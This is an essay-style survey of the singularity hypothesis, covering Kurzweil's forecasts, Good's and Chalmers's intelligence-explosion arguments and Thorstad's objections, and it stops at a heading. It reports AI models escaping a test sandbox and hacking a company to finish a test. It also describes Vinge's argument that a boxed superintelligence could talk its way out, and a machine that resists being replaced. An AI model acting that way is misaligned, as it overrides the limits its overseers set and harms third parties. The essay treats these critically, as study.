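# The technological singularity: whether superintelligent AI would escape human control, and what it would do to human self-understanding

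## What the singularity scenario claims

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which people can no longer predict or control the changes driven by artificial intelligence (AI). In the usual telling, engineers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, the interval between generations shrinks, and within years or even months the most capable minds on Earth are no longer human. One fear is that people might lose the ability to direct or stop what they have built. Another is that they might no longer be able to see intelligence as what sets human beings apart, as they have long done.

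In 2026 the word "singularity" moved from science fiction and futurism into letters to investors. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several declarations that it had arrived or was beginning. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun in 2026, while Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, placed humanity in its "foothills". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026). But by December he was placing the world on the eve of the singularity, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc,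 2026). The Collisons conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", and much of that fuzziness comes from its history.

### Where the word came from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the word "singularity" into print in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation between them about technology that kept accelerating and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence account does not make clear which of them chose the phrase. In mathematics, a function has no limit, finite or infinite, at an essential singularity, so the image suggests disorder more than speed. Nothing in the passage concerns intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract scientific achievement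 because "entirely different things" might occupy the human mind.

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a short column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling" at the subject. He wrote in the column that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

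Ten years later, Vinge gave a longer statement at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress, only faster. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the arrival of something smarter than people, without which the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

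The essay describes how its prediction could turn out wrong, which later prophecies often don't do. Vinge reasoned that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Designers would then fail to automate their increasingly complex work, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up. People would probably remember the period as a golden age.

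### Three claims under one name

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools and complained about writers who combine them into "Singularity paste". His classification, which is still useful, gives each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological change accelerates because technology helps people build more technology, so anyone who expects the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will underestimate the change. The strong form of this claim holds that the trends are smooth enough to date future inventions, and Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045. *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006) defines it as a future period in which change comes so fast that it alters human existence irreversibly. In the first chapter of his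 2005 book, hosted by The Kurzweil Library, he explains that growth rates will stay finite, unlike in a mathematical singularity, where a quantity grows without bound by a finite date. He adds that the change will look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves. Kurzweil expects most of humanity to merge with its machines, which would leave little room for conflict between the two.

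Vinge claimed that people cannot predict what happens after the singularity. People can forecast other people because they can roughly imagine being them, but they cannot do this for a mind well above their own. "Things are completely unknowable beyond that point", he told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview archived by Elon University. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could say where it would move next would have to play as well as it did. The example also shows a weakness in the claim, because a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still be fairly sure who will win. Vinge himself did not consistently treat the future as completely unknowable, since his 1993 essay guesses at the world after the singularity by analogy with how humans treat animals.

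The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities will also be better at designing machines, and will build a better machine still. Yudkowsky compares the strong form of this idea to a nuclear chain reaction, because it requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one initial advance leads to a total of ten improvements, including the first, and the process dies out, but if it is slightly above 1, the process never stops by itself.

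The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims contradict one another. Extending today's chip trends to 2099 means predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible if the event horizon claim is true. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace, which is false if there is an intelligence explosion. There is a similar tension in the fear of losing control. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would resist being switched off is predicting its behaviour, so they cannot also hold that its behaviour is unpredictable.

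The declarations of 2026 cover only some of these claims. Stripe's evidence, as Kahn reports it, is that incorporations through one of its products more than doubled and new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. These figures are evidence of acceleration, but not of machines designing machines. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the singularity as AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep pace, and adds that AI now contributes to its own development, so he asserts both acceleration and the beginning of a loop. He titled the speech "Inside the Event Horizon", but he used it to tell economists what to expect, which nobody could do inside the horizon Vinge describes.

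### The terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. None exists. Deep Blue does not come close to qualifying, because it outperformed everyone only at chess. As an example, Vinge imagined a mind of human quality that runs a million times faster and so does about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. He called this "weak superhumanity" and suspected that a real superintelligence would be stranger. He noted that a dog's mind running at very high speed might think for a thousand years without reaching one human insight.

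Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help design better successors, which contribute more in turn, with or without humans in the loop. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who thinks the term covers too much, contrasts two systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero became very strong at chess and Go by playing against itself, but it isn't an example of recursive self-improvement because it worked inside a learning framework that people had fixed and designed nothing itself. AlphaEvolve is a fair example because it proposes and tests changes to algorithms, some of which go into training the language model it runs on.

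If the loop ran fast enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion, compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. But their standard requires autonomy, and a laboratory whose staff use each model to build the next could form a loop without meeting it. The loop could also include hardware. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production, and predicts that software feedback will come first because training a model takes less time than building a factory.

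An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files and the web. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, acting as agents in a test of their capabilities, had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI, as reported by ABC News, they were looking for material that would help them complete the test. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The break-in fits this definition, although one could argue that the models pursued the intended goal by unintended means. Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, temporarily or for good. The incident was a small example of this while the models were acting outside the environment meant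 to hold them, but it is poor evidence for anything larger. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's objection that the breach does not prove Altman's claim. The objection is sound, because skill at hacking does not imply a self-accelerating loop.

### What AI could do in December 2026

Most arguments about the singularity are older than the AI systems they now seem to describe. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to Clark, Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, though this figure measures volume, not quality. In September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of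 fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Klainerman says up to 10,000 agents worked on it in tandem. In October, the company released 722 papers on more than 370 open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also produced with AI. Old objections such as "a machine will never do original mathematics" therefore no longer hold. Klainerman still objects that solving problems, even famous ones, does not amount to inventing new concepts or to sustaining one's own improvement without people.

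### Two fears that do not need each other

In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey of the field, the philosopher Vincent Müller mentions the fear that AI may end the era of human control on Earth. Separately, he suggests that AI gets "closer to our skin" than other technologies because it aims at machines with a feature central to how people see themselves, as feeling, thinking, intelligent beings. Discussions of the singularity tend to combine these two fears, as if the same machine would necessarily both take control and humble people.

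Vinge imagined perfect control of a superintelligence as having "a willing slave, who has 1000 times your capabilities in every way", which grants every safe wish and still has 99.9% of its time free. He found the dream wonderful, but its beneficiaries would live among benevolent gods in "a new universe we never really understood". They would still control their machines in the ordinary sense, but would no longer be the ones who understand things. A mild version of this loss has already happened. Kahn describes mathematicians who grieved for the loss of human achievement after OpenAI's October release, although no system had disobeyed anyone.

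An AI could also escape human control without changing how people understand themselves. A system that was very good at breaking into computers, but mediocre at poetry, diplomacy and plumbing, could do great harm without giving anyone reason to rethink what a human being is. Vinge's argument that a machine could not be confined relies only on its speed. He compared the machine to a prisoner locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The argument about confinement assumes that the machine wants to get out, and the argument about rules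 assumes that nobody can restrain the competition. Both assumptions are open to dispute, but neither requires a machine that surpasses people at everything.

The evidence comes from ten cases, chosen to test each step of the scenario and each of the two fears. Three are forecasts of an intelligence explosion or arguments for one, one is a mathematical model of such an explosion, and one is the record of AI's part in AI research during 2026. Of the other five, two concern control and three concern human self-understanding.

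## Kurzweil's forecast from accelerating computing power

Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast on the falling price of computing. According to the critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts that in 2029 a machine will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". He dates the singularity to 2045, by which time he expects merging with machines to have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold. He derives both dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in a 2001 essay and made the basis of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He returned to the subject in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

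### How the law works

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, each stage supplies the tools for the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Better tools speed up the next improvement, which he says produces exponential growth. His main measure is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, which he plots for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century.

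Kurzweil grants that no single technology can sustain exponential growth, because each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation by Intel cofounder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when the parts would be only a few atoms wide. But he counted four technologies before the chip: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each took over as the one before it neared its limits, so the S-curves joined into one long exponential. He thought the sixth technology would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

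The growth rate itself also rises. On Kurzweil's figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He explains this with money. In his model, knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to the computing power in use, which gives ordinary exponential growth if spending stays constant. Since better computers attract more spending, he lets spending grow exponentially too, and then the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is double-exponential growth. (The solution he prints is a slower curve, but anyone who solves his equations does get a double exponential.)

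Double-exponential growth is very fast, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil considered equations in which growth does reach infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. He thought they were unlikely to describe the world, because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge with finite matter and energy. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he told a critic that "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

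### From a price curve to 2045

At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, computing power increases about a millionfold in 40 years (2^20 = 1,048,576). If it doubles every year, it increases about a trillionfold, so a small change in the assumed doubling time greatly changes the result.

Kurzweil's dates require the growth rate of computing power to keep rising, so it isn't enough for Moore's law to continue or for a successor to match it. He estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On his 2001 curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023 and the computing power of ten billion brains around 2049. That ten-billionfold improvement takes about 33 doublings in 26 years, or one every nine and a half months. At one doubling every two years, it would take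 until 2089.

The 2005 book reaches its date of 2045 in a similar way. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. In it, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, so a trillion dollars buys 10^26, roughly what Kurzweil credits to all living human brains together. He puts the singularity at the point where the computation reaches a billion times that amount. AI Impacts describes the date as largely an extrapolation from hardware, combined with a guess about how much computation would transform society. The guess is hard to defend because nothing on the curve distinguishes a billion from a thousand or a trillion. At one doubling a year, each factor of a thousand moves the date by ten years.

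The curve tracks the price of computation, so it also cannot show what motives the machines would have or what they would do, though Kurzweil's predictions about this may be right. He wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion that they could pull the plug. Yet he expected superhuman minds to look like "transcendent servants" to people who had not enhanced themselves, and he thought civilisation would remain human.

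### How his earlier predictions turned out

In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many more predictions that can be checked, listed for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 2009 list himself. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. The first two groups give him a success rate of 86%. Luu notes in a review of futurists' records that others often repeat this figure.

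Kurzweil marked his own predictions generously. He counted his prediction that clothing and jewellery would commonly contain computers as correct, partly because people carried devices in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He defended his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. He had a better case for his prediction of telephones that translate speech. He found none on sale in June 2009, but by December speech translation apps were among the most popular smartphone applications.

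In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided predictions from the same book into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, working through a website called Youtopia, gave 30% of its ratings on the true side and 57% on the false side. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

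The 2019 list did worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements from it, and about half of their ratings were "false", the lowest grade. They all rejected the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eyes. They rated highly a forecast, far from obvious in 1999, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

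These percentages are rough. Kurzweil wrote, for example, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list counts this as two predictions. The first failed, and the second, which was unlikely to fail, came true. Many of the predictions also depend on the same fall in chip prices, so they are not independent tests. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but the predictions are too varied to calculate how many would come true by chance.

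A reader who commented on Armstrong's results in 2020 noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software. This is a problem for his forecast, which is based on hardware. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach his estimate of the brain's computing power, 2 × 10^16 operations per second, by 2010, but the first to pass it on the standard benchmark, China's Tianhe-2, did so in 2013. The price of computing is much further behind his forecast. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second at standard precision. Per dollar, this is about 1/400 of what Kurzweil expected for 2023. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, but this only partly closes the gap.

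Müller writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that computing power has grown faster since about 2010 than Kurzweil predicted. He attributes this to cheaper computation and a massive increase in investment. His claim is plausible for the total computing power used for AI, because companies have spent far more on it, but it is not true of the computing power that $1,000 buys.

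### 2029, seen from late 2026

The 2029 date looks much more plausible in December 2026 than it did in 1999, given what AI can now do in software and mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that AI has a long history of exaggerated forecasts, but that most predictions of the last five years were too low and progress with robots is taking longer. "Everything that any human being can do" includes physical tasks such as repairing a boiler and dressing a toddler, so the literal forecast may well fail. A version limited to work at a computer could come true on time or early.

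In 2001 Kurzweil thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to be able to scan it from inside by 2030. Engineers instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text. He had allowed for something like this too, since he expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s and eventually to work through the world's literature. If a machine trained this way met his 2029 standard, it would suggest that people find some way to get the software once they have enough computing power. But it would be weak evidence for his 2045 forecast, which depends on the price of computing falling ever faster.

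### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that exponential growth never lasts. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess takes Kurzweil literally and argues that if progress doubles in 14 years, then again in seven, and so on, the reasoning soon becomes absurd. Intervals that keep halving add up to only 28 years, after which progress would be infinite. Double-exponential growth avoids this problem because its doubling times shrink more slowly and never add up to a finite period. Kurzweil's general reply is that when one technology's growth flattens, another technology replaces it. He also accepts that physics limits computation. In 2001 he thought these limits would not matter for a century or more, while in 2010 he expected to reach them late in this century, still well after 2045.

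Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, but an exponential model can still be a good guide if the plateau is many orders of magnitude away. The disagreement is about how high the plateau is and whether the next technology will arrive in time. Kurzweil argues that it will, citing four earlier transitions from one computing technology to the next. The fifth has not gone as he described, since manufacturers now stack memory chips in three dimensions but still make processors from silicon.

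Critics also suspect Kurzweil of choosing examples that fit his forecast. He claims that the pace of technical progress in general, not just the fall in the price of computing, doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The correct total under his assumption is closer to 15,000, because he seems to credit each decade with the speed it reaches at its end. Progress in general has no unit, so he relies on milestones, from the first cells to *Homo sapiens* to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. In the 2005 book he responded to the suspicion by plotting fifteen lists of milestones, including ones from Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which show the same pattern. This rules out the idea that he invented the pattern, but all the lists could share a bias. People know the recent past in more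 detail and divide it into more milestones, so the gaps would shrink even if the pace of change had been steady.

By 2010 Kurzweil was applying his law of accelerating returns only to information technologies. He dismissed a joke about razors going from one blade to two to four by saying that shavers are "not (yet) an information technology". This restriction excludes counterexamples such as airliners, which fly no faster than they did in 1970, but it also excludes fire and the wheel, which he used as evidence in 2001.

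Another objection is that processing power is not intelligence. Müller sees "obvious weaknesses" in equating the two, and complains that Kurzweil seems to treat intelligence as a single quantity on which all minds can be ranked, without discussing it at length. Kurzweil had conceded in 2001 that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and that the organisation of a mind matters as well. He also argued that misjudging the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 would shift his dates by only about six years. This is a good reply to anyone who disputes the number of neurons, but it doesn't help if intelligence also requires a new idea, because falling computing prices don't determine when ideas arrive. The last decade has supported Kurzweil more than his critics on this point, and Müller himself attributes most progress in AI to faster processors, larger storage and higher investment.

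The objection with the best data behind it is that sustaining the trend takes more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this for Moore's law. They divided the combined research spending of Intel, Samsung and more than two dozen other semiconductor firms and equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers, to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that chip density grew at a steady 35% a year, doubling every two years, so research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. Their most conservative count of the spending still gives an eightfold fall.

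Kurzweil could answer that his model already includes rising investment and that the chip was an ageing technology by 2014. But in his model more spending makes growth faster, while in these data it only kept growth from slowing. At the pace Bloom and colleagues measured, research effort doubles about every ten years, and an industry that relies on human researchers will eventually run short of people or money. Kurzweil's solution is to replace the researchers. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent and a thousand times as fast as today's, who would begin by making themselves even more intelligent. After that point, his forecast depends less on the price of computing than on the intelligence explosion that Good proposed in 1965.

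## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

I. J. Good broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Stafforini quotes a 1959 report in which Good already used the word "explosion" for what happens once a machine can design a better machine. Good thought the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race.

The argument took its familiar form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every person intellectually. Because it would also surpass people at designing machines, he concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided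 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that writers almost always leave out this condition. The condition is odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, and they could trust its advice only if it were already docile.

Good also answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. He was guessing, and much of the later dispute is about whether going from ordinary ability to ultraintelligence would take so little extra.

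The argument has a gap even if the first machine exists. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are. It can then design a machine better than any that people could design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so every generation improves on the last. But a sequence can rise forever and still stay below a ceiling, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on stays below 2. An explosion requires improvements that don't shrink too quickly, and Good's definition does not guarantee that.

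### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument from explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. David Chalmers is a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, but his version of the argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious. It runs as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
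2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as AI at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, and he adds "absent defeaters" to every line.

Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should produce it faster. The philosopher John Searle would object that a simulated brain might not understand anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence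 only by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

In *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators* (2012), David Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and that only the inhabitants of those planets would be there to notice. Its evolution on Earth is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

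Getting beyond human-level AI depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation is similarly limited, since a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, or from one that soon leads to an extendible method, something more intelligent should follow.

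Chalmers says in his reply that a small extension is enough to get from human-level AI to the next system. This seems hasty, because his human-level AI only has to match an average person, while the next system has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent person alive, which might take a large extension.

The step to superintelligence rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people create an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, the thesis implies that the best system this AI can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best that people can design, and so at least 10% more intelligent than the AI itself. With a 10% gain in every generation, intelligence reaches 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation,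 from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. But his positive evidence for it is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or "nothing of importance".

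Chalmers's reply includes a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity, including teaching teachers, so it could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity limits what any teacher can achieve. AI design may differ in both respects, but someone has to show that it does, because the wording of Good's argument fits teaching as well as AI design.

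### Defeaters and structural obstacles

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters occur when people could build the next system but choose not to, or when some of them prevent the rest from building it.

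Chalmers treats structural obstacles separately from defeaters because they mean the capacity never existed. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, people might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. Any of these would make one of his premises false, whereas a defeater would prevent the explosion even though all the premises were true.

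The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. In a piece carried by the IEET, a technology think tank, he complained that Chalmers refused to define his levels of AI and qualified every premise with "absent defeaters". The published paper does define the levels. Chalmers also doesn't count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, which would make the argument trivial. Shrinking gains in intelligence, for example, are not a defeater under his definition, so someone who expects them has to disagree with him.

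Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, and some of them concern the machines' own motives. Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also wanted there to eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations.

Stopping people from building advanced AI might be harder than restraining the machines. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to prevent human-level AI from being built. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Good reached a similar view late in life. In biographical notes from 1998 that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper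 should be "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts that they would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. On his reading, the hypothesis requires general intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Most authors therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

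Thorstad warns against extending such curves. In a well-known hyperbolic model from 1960, world population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But growth slowed, and Thorstad cites a projection in which the population levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Chalmers's argument requires much less than hyperbolic growth. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10% over five decades would be enough, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 10% a year. Thorstad's doubts count most against an explosion that takes days or months, but they still apply to this slower version, because growth would have to continue for decades without slowing.

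#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Research on computer chips shows the same pattern. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it would remain even if machines took over the research.

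He is probably right that the problems get harder, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the number of researchers can grow too. Chip density kept doubling for decades because firms kept adding researchers. A company could add AI researchers much faster, by copying a program onto every computer it can afford. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, and Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity.

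#### Bottlenecks

Thorstad takes this arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Improving AI takes electricity, minerals, factories and experiments, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a bottleneck of this kind. Each agent searches for improvements by testing hypotheses. It picks the best one available with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. When productive hypotheses are rare, r is close to zero, so an agent with β = 0.9 can find them at most nine times as fast as one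 with β = 0.1. The advantage never exceeded 8.9-fold in the simulations. More intelligence also did not shorten the tests. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, up from 9.4 with quick tests.

The ceiling of nine depends on the value of 0.1 that Luuk gave the ordinary agent. With a value of 0.009, it would be 100. His agents cannot invent a test that needs fewer resources, or one that settles several hypotheses at once, although good scientists do this routinely. The simulation gives better support for the limit on speed, since cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is. But Luuk notes that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. Much AI research is digital, although training a large model can take months and a great deal of hardware.

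Even if research could speed up only tenfold, a field would do a century of work in a decade. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt an explosion within days, but they don't rule out one that takes ten or twenty years.

#### Physical limits

Thorstad again takes his examples from chips. Packing in more transistors takes more energy and produces more heat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He expects any route to more intelligent machines to run into similar limits eventually.

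Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits on intelligence but sees little reason to think that humans are close to them. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least that much intelligence for very little power, and it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. Thorstad's limits also may not contradict Chalmers at all. Chalmers says that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was missing. If it counts as a defeater, his premises can be true even if a lack of electricity prevents the explosion.

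#### Weak returns from computation

Thorstad cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible.

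The straight lines depend partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ability is usually measured by Elo rating. A player with a 400-point lead should outscore the opponent ten to one, and a player with an 800-point lead should do so a hundred to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and calling only one of them growth in ability would be arbitrary.

The choice of scale is a problem for Chalmers too. He concedes that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that the argument fails. He asks for a measure that fits ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent, but those judgements are little help in deciding whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another.

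Thorstad challenged defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure that does grow exponentially. The length of software tasks that AI agents can finish is a candidate, since it rose from minutes in 2023 to a day or more in 2026. It is also close to the ability that matters here, which is doing AI research.

#### How Thorstad reads Chalmers and Bostrom

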